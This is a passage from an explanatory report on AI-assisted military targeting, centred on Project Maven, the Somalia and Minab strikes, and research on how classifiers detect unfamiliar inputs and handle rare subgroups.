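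*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, connects this detail from Manson's book with what a survivor named Barakat told NPR. Barakat and two friends worked at an olive press and were driving home when the attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

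If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly marked a vehicle that people had missed, which would count as a particularly good result in a test. But the commander needed to know whether the people inside were coming to fight. A detector trained on kinds of object has no label for that, and adding one might not help, because farm workers and fighters, like allied and enemy T-72s, can look the same from the air.

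The label "vehicle" is equally likely whether or not the vehicle carries fighters, so under Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds. If one in 20 vehicles on that road at night carried fighters, the chance for this one was still one in 20 after the detection. The nearby raid may have raised that chance, since a vehicle approaching a battle is more suspicious than one on a quiet road, but people made that inference. They may also have had little else to go on. An observer who had followed the vehicle from the olive press would have known where it had been, but a detection box that first appears during a raid doesn't show that.

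Maven did help in one sense, because without it people might have missed the vehicle. If the vehicle had carried armed men, detecting it could have saved soldiers' lives. But a detector that finds more vehicles also gives its users more such decisions, often in a hurry. The extra detections help only if users can tell who is inside.

### Did civilian harm rise after Maven reached Somalia?

One strike isn't enough to tell whether such errors are common. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

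| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could be luck, because with so few strikes, a difference of that size would turn up roughly one time in four even if nothing had changed.

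Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster, but the rules also changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

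These changes came so close to Maven's arrival that a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from Maven's. The looser rules applied for the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Comparing those nine months with the time after December would hold the main rule constant but leave even fewer strikes to count, and the fighting itself may have changed. Researchers most need a record of which strikes used Maven's detections. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without it.

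Other evidence suggests a small role, at least at first. As Manson told Hendrix, the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the tool. Somalia would also be an unlikely place to find the effects of missing training data, because Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of footage from that country.

The Airwars data are more useful against the claim by some of Maven's supporters that AI protects civilians by making strikes more precise. Shabibi found no evidence of this in Somalia. A large reduction in harm per strike should have shown up in the figures, unless the looser rules cancelled it out. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reported response included no data.

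### The Minab school strike

The strike on a school in Minab, which commentators often cite as a failure of AI, was a failure of data. The published evidence points to the operational data, and no public source shows that a gap in training data played a part.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The counts vary. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent, while reports from September said a little over 120 children died.

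Press accounts, most of them from anonymous officials, describe a series of failures that began long before the war:

1. The school building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 a wall went up between them. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building had gone, that it had three public entrances, and that somebody had painted a sports field on the asphalt and the walls blue and pink, The New York Times (2026) found.
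2. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note. The note didn't reach the people who needed it because the military's systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.
3. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target code for the building, which it passed to Central Command, marked it as a military target.
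4. The platform that staff used to develop targets displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior officers ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The rough test from the start of this report points fairly clearly to the information supplied, rather than a gap in training. A competent planner given only the same database entry would also have taken the building for part of a base. With a recent satellite photograph, they would probably have noticed the sports field. An ordinary web search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. A training gap might have led a model to call the school a barracks even after looking at a current image, but no account describes this happening.

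AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) adds that the military had shortened the time for each target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor points out that the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had identified long before. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

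These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong label was in the database before Maven read it, so the software probably didn't create the error. But Maven helped the military strike over 1,000 targets in a day, and a faster process leaves less time to question each record. If one in ten of those targets had carried an alert about old intelligence, and an analyst had spent half an hour on each alert, the checks would have taken about 50 hours. A large headquarters could have found that time, but according to CNN, senior officers chose not to.

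The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, says that an investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report to the command in April, but officials said they needed to look further into years-old mistakes. It adds that the military had not ordered the usual full intelligence review by early July. Central Command shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a few officers, even though other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used it. In July, the Associated Press found that the administration had not directly accepted blame, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Without the published findings,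 nearly everything known about the causes comes from leaks, and the full report could change that account, including the role of training data.

*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command has since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also uses more open-source information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

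More open-source information would probably have helped at Minab, given the business listings. The new flags are less certain to help, because staff had alerts before the strike and officers overrode them. Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If an analyst rejects a target because it is now a school, somebody has to change the original record separately, or the old label may reappear in the next plan.

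The feature that helps judge a building's use could add the training data problem to a process that had failed for other reasons. The public accounts don't explain how the feature works. If it relies on a model that learned from examples what schools look like, it may recognise a school with a painted sports field and miss one that meets in a rented house. Its developers would need to test it on both kinds of school in the countries where the military plans to use it.

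## Can a model warn that a case lies outside its training data?

A tool that can't recognise a school in a rented house would do less harm if it could flag the building as unlike its training examples. Researchers have built many such warnings. They work well on inputs that are very different from the training data, such as an ordinary photograph fed to a radar classifier, but much less well on the cases where analysts most need them, such as a new launcher that resembles a familiar truck.

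### The confidence score can rise far from the data

The obvious candidate for a warning is the confidence score already on the screen. In most classifiers it comes from the softmax formula. With f(k) as the raw score for label k out of K labels:

confidence in label k = e^f(k) / (e^f(1) + e^f(2) + … + e^f(K))

The shares add up to 1 over the known labels, even for an object that fits none of them. The top share can also rise as an input moves away from the training data, because the gaps between the raw scores can widen. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a very common type of network, whose calculation is made up of many straight-line pieces, each covering one region of possible inputs. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that goes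 on forever. From there the raw scores follow straight lines, and for almost any input the gap between the top score and the rest keeps growing. Doubling raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top label's share from 67% to 87%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99.3%, even though the object is no easier to identify.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. But experiments in the same paper showed the same problem with images. A network trained on small photographs in ten classes had an average top score of 95% on new images of those classes. Its average top score was still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise, although an even spread over the ten labels would give each one 10%. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images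 would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues then also trained the network on noise images, rewarding it for spreading its confidence evenly across the classes. The average score fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But it stayed at 76% on photographs of other everyday objects in the same style. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data. This prevents extreme confidence there, but a new launcher may be too similar to the familiar trucks for the extra class to score highest.

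### Calibration decays when conditions change

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

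In the Air Force's 2021 test, with a confidence of 90% and perhaps 25% of answers right, the gap was about 65 percentage points.

Developers often correct the scores with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number. With a divisor of 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The top label stays the same, but its probability drops from 67% to 51%. Developers choose the divisor that works best on held-out images, which normally come from the same places and seasons as the training data.

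Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether the correction still works when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths, to two sets of photographs. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. The first figure in each pair is the median across the distorted versions, and a quarter of the versions had a larger error than the second figure.

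| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 |
| Ten networks averaged | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped on these photographs, but for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions the scores were still off by 18 points or more. On a third data set, which recorded clicks on advertisements, calibration was slightly worse with temperature scaling than without it (a median error of 11.3 points against 9.7). Models that were well calibrated before the shift did not usually stay well calibrated after it.

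Calibration can also mislead even when the data has not shifted, because it is an average across cases. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 vehicles, each with a score of 85%. It correctly labels 836 of the 950 vehicles in the desert and 14 of the 50 in snow. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, since 850 of the 1,000 labels are correct, but in snow only 28% are correct.

### Disagreement among several models

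The last row of the table comes from an ensemble, a group of models that developers train separately on the same data from different random starting values. The models tend to give similar answers where training examples are plentiful, but their answers spread out where examples are scarce because the random start matters more.

If five models give a vehicle a 95%, 90%, 30%, 20% and 15% chance of being a tank, the average is 50%, a much better warning than the 95% a user might have got from the first model alone. The spread also helps show why the result is uncertain. If all five models had given 50%, the image might be ambiguous, such as a blurred shape that is a tank half the time. Probasco and colleagues compare this kind of uncertainty to a fair coin, since no number of past tosses reveals the next one. More training images would probably help when the models disagree, but not when the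 image is ambiguous.

Ensembles did best on most measures in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and five models were enough to get most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under strong distortion, so the gain didn't come from size alone. But five models need about five times the computing and storage of one, which is hard to accommodate on a small drone. Stadelmann and colleagues add that methods of this kind require specialised expertise and are often missing from commercial systems.

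Models that agree can still be wrong, because they all learned from the same examples. If every tank in the training data stood on sand, five models may all rely on the sand. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its answers with scores of 90% or more were right.

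### Distance from the training examples

A developer can also measure how far a new input lies from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because a small shift in a vehicle's position changes most of them. The usual method instead takes the list of numbers that the network produces just before its final step and measures its distance from the nearest training example's list. The system then flags any input that is further away than, say, 99% of familiar examples.

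*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, reports a test of this on radar images of vehicles. The researchers trained small networks on simulated images with heavy noise added, then tried them on several other collections, including real images from the old MSTAR set. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined closely.

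| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The method also flagged every one of 7,200 ordinary photographs and 7,200 images of pure noise. It could therefore detect unfamiliar images, but its flags were a poor guide to the networks' errors. The networks made almost no mistakes on the clean simulated images, yet the method flagged about half or more of them. It flagged fewer of the real images, on which the networks made more mistakes. At the steep angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate, though that set had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

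On the real images from similar angles, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones, so the flags had some value. But among the images that the detector passed as familiar, the least accurate network misclassified 23.7%, and even the best misclassified 8.3%. For the least accurate network, that works out to about 194 of its 417 errors flagged, along with 212 correctly classified images.

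### Near misses defeat most detectors

Researchers have published dozens of other detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Some use the network's raw scores, some measure distances, and some combine the two. Researchers commonly test a detector by setting its threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the testers choose, so a vendor could quote very different figures for the same classifier. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled an unusually hard set from ImageNet images that carried one of its 1,000 labels but showed something outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked each image against the closest alternatives and kept 655. With a strong recent classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each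 test, 1.2% of the unfamiliar images went undetected in an older test with plants, 16.9% in a more careful test called NINCO, and 65.0% in the new one.

No combination of model and detector let through fewer than 51% of the new images. The best results came from models that connect images with text. Such a model can compare an image with the names of the known classes and also with a list of names outside them, and raise a flag when the outside names fit better. The choice of outside names made a large difference:

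- With no outside names, an average of 77.8% of the unfamiliar images got through.
- With names from a general dictionary, 74.6% did.
- With close relatives of each known class, which a language model suggested, the figure was 58.6%.
- With the true names of the objects, only 13.8% got through.

The models could therefore distinguish most of the objects once someone had named the right alternatives. This suggests that a list of look-alike vehicles would be more useful to a military tool than a long list of unrelated objects. Such a list wouldn't help with a secret launcher with no public name or photographs.

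Even a detector this good would raise mostly false alarms when new types are rare. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 familiar vehicles and 20 launchers of a new type. At the usual threshold, it would flag 500 of the familiar vehicles. It would miss 51% of the new launchers, so it would flag about ten and pass the other ten as familiar. An analyst would have to check about 510 flags to find the ten new launchers among them.

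In aircraft and satellite images, a tool has to find an object before it can flag it as unfamiliar, a difficulty that whole-image tests leave out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, note that detectors often mistake an unknown object for a similar known one or ignore it as background. Objects outside the training categories aren't boxed in the training images, so training can teach the detector to treat them as background. A flag attached to each detection won't appear for an object the detector missed.

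Their system first scores whether a patch contains an object of any type, then estimates how specifically the object can be identified. A new class of destroyer, for example, might clearly be a warship without matching any known class. In tests on three collections of overhead images, the system found more unknown objects than earlier methods did. The field is still young, and Wang, Ji and colleagues argue in *RS-OOD* (2025) that most existing detectors and tests are poorly suited to overhead images, because labelled data are scarce and scenes contain objects at very different scales. *HOpenCls* (2025) compared methods on images that record many wavelengths of light. On a set of farmland images, some common methods accepted too many unknown crops, while others rejected too much.

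*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports a system that identifies targets from their radar echoes under jamming and accepts 99.75% of known targets as known. That figure doesn't show whether the system can detect unknown targets, because a system that accepted everything would score 100%. The more useful figure is 90.53%, the chance that a random known target gets a higher familiarity score than a random unknown one. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how many unknown targets the system accepts at the threshold in use.

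### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A tool can use any of these warnings to abstain, withholding its answer and passing the case to an analyst. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff proposed such a scheme at the US Army War College in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to detect thousands of possible targets faster than analysts could check them. If the commander accepted more risk, detections with high confidence scores could go ahead without an analyst's inspection, while the others would wait for one. A person would still have to authorise every strike.

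The scheme uses the softmax score to measure the tool's confidence and sends low-confidence cases to people. It might therefore not have sent them many of the confident errors in the Air Force's test. The officer at the final stage could still catch those errors, but with less help from earlier checks.

The radar experiment gives a rough idea of what abstention achieves. If the least accurate network handed over every real image that the distance detector flagged, analysts would receive 30% of the images, and accuracy on the rest would rise from 69% to 76%. Even if the analysts made no mistakes, combined accuracy would be about 83%. With the most accurate network, analysts would receive 32%, and accuracy on the rest would rise from 87% to 92%. A force with plenty of analysts might well accept that trade, provided the analysts examine the images they receive.

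Abstention also does not help analysts find objects the tool failed to mark. Lowrance and colleagues accept this, and write that analysts can catch missed targets only by spot-checking the sensor data without cues from the AI.

### Conformal prediction and its 95% guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, such as "tank or truck", with a guaranteed average hit rate. It works with any model. In the simplest version, a developer who wants a 95% guarantee does the following:

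1. Set aside some labelled images that the model didn't train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each, record the model's error, such as 1 minus the score it gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. For a new image, return every label whose error would be no higher than the cutoff, here every label with a score of at least 10%.

A vehicle with scores of 67% for tank, 24% for truck and 9% for car would get the set "tank or truck". A long set shows the analyst that the model can't narrow the answer down.

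The guarantee depends on the new image being drawn in the same way as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true however bad the model is, though a worse model returns longer sets. The guarantee no longer holds if the 99 images come from a desert and the new one from a snowy forest, because the new image's error is then not equally likely to take each place. A new type of launcher that isn't on the list of labels can't be in the set at all.

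Even without a shift, the 95% is an average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 vehicles a detector examines, or 2%, are parked in snow.

| | Vehicles | Correct label in the set | Hit rate |
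|---|---|---|---|
| In snow | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Elsewhere | 9,800 | 9,500 | 96.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The tool fulfils its guarantee exactly and fails on every vehicle in snow.

An analyst would prefer a 95% guarantee for each individual case. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the right answer could change abruptly inside one. For a tool that predicts a number, such as a distance, a method with this guarantee would have to return ranges of infinite average width.

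Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, covering every subgroup above a certain size. A crude way to guarantee 95% for every subgroup that makes up at least 2% of cases is to raise the overall guarantee to 99.9%. Then only 0.1% of cases can be misses, and even if they all fall in one subgroup of 2%, its miss rate is 5%. But the answers become too broad to be of much use. Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better while making no assumptions and protecting every possible subgroup.

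The result still allows guarantees for subgroups named in advance. A developer could calibrate separately on snow images and get a 95% guarantee for snow, but someone has to think of snow beforehand and collect at least 19 labelled examples. With only 18, the procedure calls for the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so it has to return every possible answer.

### Do language models know when they lack knowledge?

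A language model can write "I don't know", which an image classifier can't do unless its developers add the option. How often a language model does this depends a lot on its training. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered about the same share correctly, 24% and 22%, so the newer model mostly declined questions that the older one got wrong. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that developers can greatly reduce confident errors without adding knowledge.

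The ability is far from complete, since the newer model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. In the PhantomBench tests of 2026, models also treated nonexistent concepts much like rare real ones. The rate of wrong answers is harder to measure for questions about the intentions of an obscure militia, which usually lack the short, checkable answers that SimpleQA's questions have.

Asking the model to explain its answer is a weak check. Stadelmann and colleagues report that the model wrongly answered the riddle about the surgeon who is the boy's father, then justified its answer by saying that the riddle plays on assumptions about male surgeons. The explanation was fluent, but it fitted the usual version of the riddle.

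Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues described a better check, similar to an ensemble, in *Nature* in 2024. The user asks the model the same question several times, and software groups the answers by meaning. If ten answers name six different commanders, the model is probably inventing them. The answer is more likely to be right if all ten name the same commander. But the method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, which might happen if its training data contained a false report.

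### Familiar images with a different meaning

All these warnings depend on something unusual in the input or in the model's response to it, so they can't help when the input looks entirely normal but its meaning has changed. The allied T-72 that looks just like the enemy's is an example. Statisticians would describe this as a change in the probability of the label given the image, while the images stay as common as before.

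A warning calculated from the image alone must give the same result for identical images, so if an enemy tank triggers no warning, an allied tank that looks the same will not trigger one either. The models in an ensemble will agree on both images, and both are equally close to the training examples. Lowering the threshold until the allied tank triggers a warning would also flag every enemy tank that looks the same. The tool could tell them apart only with other information, such as position reports from the allied army, which somebody would have to supply and keep current.

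## Can better data or different training close the gaps?

A warning can stop an analyst from trusting a wrong answer, but getting the right one requires changing the model. Developers can train it on new examples or make better use of the ones they have. New examples have worked better so far, but they take time to collect, and some targets are almost impossible to photograph.

### Retraining Maven for Ukraine

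When Maven's detectors failed in Ukraine in early 2022, the US military collected new satellite images, including many that showed the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Vendors retrained the detectors on these images and the detection scores began to recover, but "that took time", Manson told The Wire China.

It is unclear how long this took. Manson also told Bateman that the team had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain the algorithms overnight. Both statements can be true if one training run took a night and the whole recovery took many runs. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At 30 seconds an image, labelling them would take about 83 hours, which 20 annotators could finish in an afternoon. Collecting the images may have taken longer, because a satellite has to pass over the right place under a clear sky.

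Kraus gives a rough upper limit on how long the detectors took to recover. The invasion began in February, and by May, after some early technical difficulties, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. It sent 267 on its busiest day, but that number also depended on staff and procedures, so it doesn't show exactly when the detectors recovered.

No public account gives the scores after retraining. The detectors were still producing many false detections long afterwards, and York (2024), summarising a New York Times report from two years into the war, described Maven's battlefield results as mixed. The convoy may also have provided little variety for training. Hundreds of tanks on one road in one season can teach a model to recognise Russian tanks in snow, but not much about recognising a lone tank under trees in June.

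### Collecting Chinese ships in advance

The Maven team tried to collect images for a possible war with China before it needed them. When it wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team obtained such data after some resistance from the Navy, and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared sensors, buoys and vessels ranging from destroyers to dhows.

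The resulting detectors could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but on drones the effort "fell flat to some extent", Manson told Bateman. More pictures of destroyers wouldn't have solved the problems. Developers had adapted algorithms made for satellite images and had difficulty fitting them to many kinds of drone. Algorithms also arrived late, and some companies preferred to use their own.

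Some officials think a weaker detector would be good enough at sea. They told Manson that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so the software would only need to detect that something was there. Gaps in the training data matter less if that assumption holds, but a fishing boat that stayed behind would be in great danger.

### Resampling and reweighting

When new images aren't available, developers can change how much the existing ones count. In the earlier example with 9,900 desert images and 100 snow images, plain training preferred model A, which got 1% of desert images and 60% of snow images wrong, to model B, which got 2% and 20% wrong. There are two simple ways to change that preference:

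- In reweighting, each snow image counts 99 times as much as a desert image, either in the error calculation or because the training program draws it 99 times as often. The two groups then have equal influence. Model A's average error becomes 30.5% and model B's 11%, so training prefers model B.
- In subsampling, the developer keeps all 100 snow images and a random 100 of the desert images, and discards the rest.

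Reweighting adds no information, since the model still sees the same 100 snow images. It also has little effect on a network large enough to fit every training image, because an error of zero is still zero when multiplied by 99. Subsampling often works better, even though it throws away 98% of the data in this example. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for simple classifiers that draw a straight boundary between two labels. The most extreme examples largely determine where the boundary goes, and a large group has more of them, so it pushes the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this effect.

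### Logit adjustment

Another method corrects for the label frequencies a model has learned, which act as a prior. The raw scores that a classifier calculates for each label are also called logits. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract more from the scores of common labels than from those of rare ones:

adjusted score for label y = f(y) − τ × log π(y)

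Here f(y) is the raw score, π(y) is the label's share of the training examples, and τ, usually 1, sets the strength of the correction. The tool then picks the label with the highest adjusted score.

With τ = 1, this is the same as dividing each probability by the label's share of the training examples. In the earlier example, a model gave a vehicle a 17% chance of being a launcher because launchers made up 1% of its training examples. Dividing the unrounded 16.8% by 0.01 gives 16.8, and dividing the 83.2% for "truck" by 0.99 gives 0.84. The odds are now 20 to 1 in favor of a launcher, or about 95%, so the tool raises an alert.

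Developers can apply the correction to a finished model without retraining it, or build it into training by adding τ × log π(y) to each raw score when they calculate the error. In training, the model then has to give a rare label a larger lead over common ones before its error becomes small. Menon and colleagues measured the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each label, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. On iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, the balanced error fell from 38.7% with plain training to 34.0% with the correction applied afterwards and 33.6% with the correction during training. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, it fell from 53.1% to 49.7% and 48.9%, respectively. These are useful gains from a method that needs very little extra computation, but the model was still wrong about half the time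 on the ImageNet images.

The correction also worsens performance on common labels. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested a method that places rare objects on backgrounds from common classes, combining it with resampling, with logit adjustment, and with both. The test used CIFAR-100 photographs, with 100 times as many training images for the most common class as for the rarest.

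| Added method | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Combining logit adjustment with a second correction for class frequencies raised accuracy on the rare classes by about five points over logit adjustment alone, but lowered accuracy on the common classes by almost 14 points. Menon and colleagues had warned against correcting for the same frequencies twice.

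The right amount of correction depends on where a force is going. If launchers are as rare there as in the training data, the tool needs no correction. If they make up 30% of the vehicles, the tool should subtract the log of their old share from their score and add the log of the new one. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that the frequencies in use are usually unknown, and that methods of this kind tend to fail when developers don't know the training frequencies either. Even when developers know the training frequencies, the model may have learned a slightly different prior from the one they imply. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned prior from the model's outputs, which added between 0.2 and 1.7 points of accuracy in its tests.

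A deeper limit is that the formula assumes only the frequencies change, and launchers look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few examples of a rare class can't guarantee this. If all the launchers in the training data stood in a desert, the correction raises the score of anything that looks a little like a desert launcher, but does nothing specific for launchers in snow.

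### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, deals with subgroups directly. Instead of the lowest average error, Sagawa and colleagues look for the model whose worst subgroup does best:

minimise, over all models, the largest of (average loss in subgroup 1, …, average loss in subgroup m)

In the desert and snow example, the method compares 60% with 20%, the worst result for each model, and picks model B. In practice, training goes like this:

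1. The developer records the subgroup of every training image and gives all subgroups the same weight.
2. The program calculates the current loss in each subgroup.
3. It raises the weight of the subgroups with high losses and lowers the others, so that the weights still add up to 1. With a typical setting, losses of 0.2 in the desert and 2.0 in snow would change weights of 50% and 50% to about 46% and 54%.
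4. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, then returns to step 2.

Group DRO needs a safeguard against memorisation. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any subgroup, so the method has no worst subgroup to focus on. With ordinary settings, it raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds combination from 60.0% to 76.9%, but accuracy for blond men in the celebrity photographs stayed at 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network had fitted every image, accuracy reached 86.0% for the Waterbirds combination and 88.3% for blond men.

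Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 93.2%, which means the error rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.8%. A unit that hardly ever encounters the rare combination would be better off with the plain model.

### Comparisons with simple methods

Later comparisons cast doubt on how much the cleverer methods add. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on two image and two text data sets, giving each method the same number of attempts to find good settings. The table shows accuracy in the worst subgroup, averaged over the four data sets. The first column uses the settings that did best in the worst subgroup of a separate check set, and the second uses those with the best average accuracy on that set.

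| Method | Settings chosen by worst subgroup | Settings chosen by average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Subsampling to equal subgroups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Subsampling came within two points of Group DRO and took about an eighth of the computing time per pass. Most of Group DRO's lead came from one text data set. The choice of settings mattered more than the method. Plain training with the right check set beat Group DRO with the wrong one by almost eight points. So a developer with only a few hundred labelled images of launchers in snow should probably reserve some of them for choosing between models, even though this leaves fewer to train on.

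These methods all start with some examples of the rare subgroup. Developers have also tried to prepare models for conditions absent from training, by rewarding them for relying on features that stay the same across several known conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with plain training on seven image collections. Each time, the researchers hid one condition, such as cartoons or one camera location, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. Across 45,900 trained networks, no method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, and Group DRO did slightly worse.

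Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's camera-trap results, based on wildlife photographs collected by Beery and colleagues, are useful for anyone deploying a detector somewhere new. Plain training got 47.2% right at the hidden locations, and the best special method got 49.3%. When they used some labelled images from the hidden location to choose the settings, plain training reached 52.7%. A small labelled sample from the new location therefore helped more than any special method, even though no network trained on it. They remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

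The comparison dates from 2020, and researchers have since reported some larger gains. But using a few well-chosen examples has continued to work well. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson retrained only the last layer of ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds, using a small set with equal numbers from all four combinations. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to about 93%, higher than with Group DRO. The networks had evidently learned what the birds looked like, and erred mainly by giving too much weight to the background.

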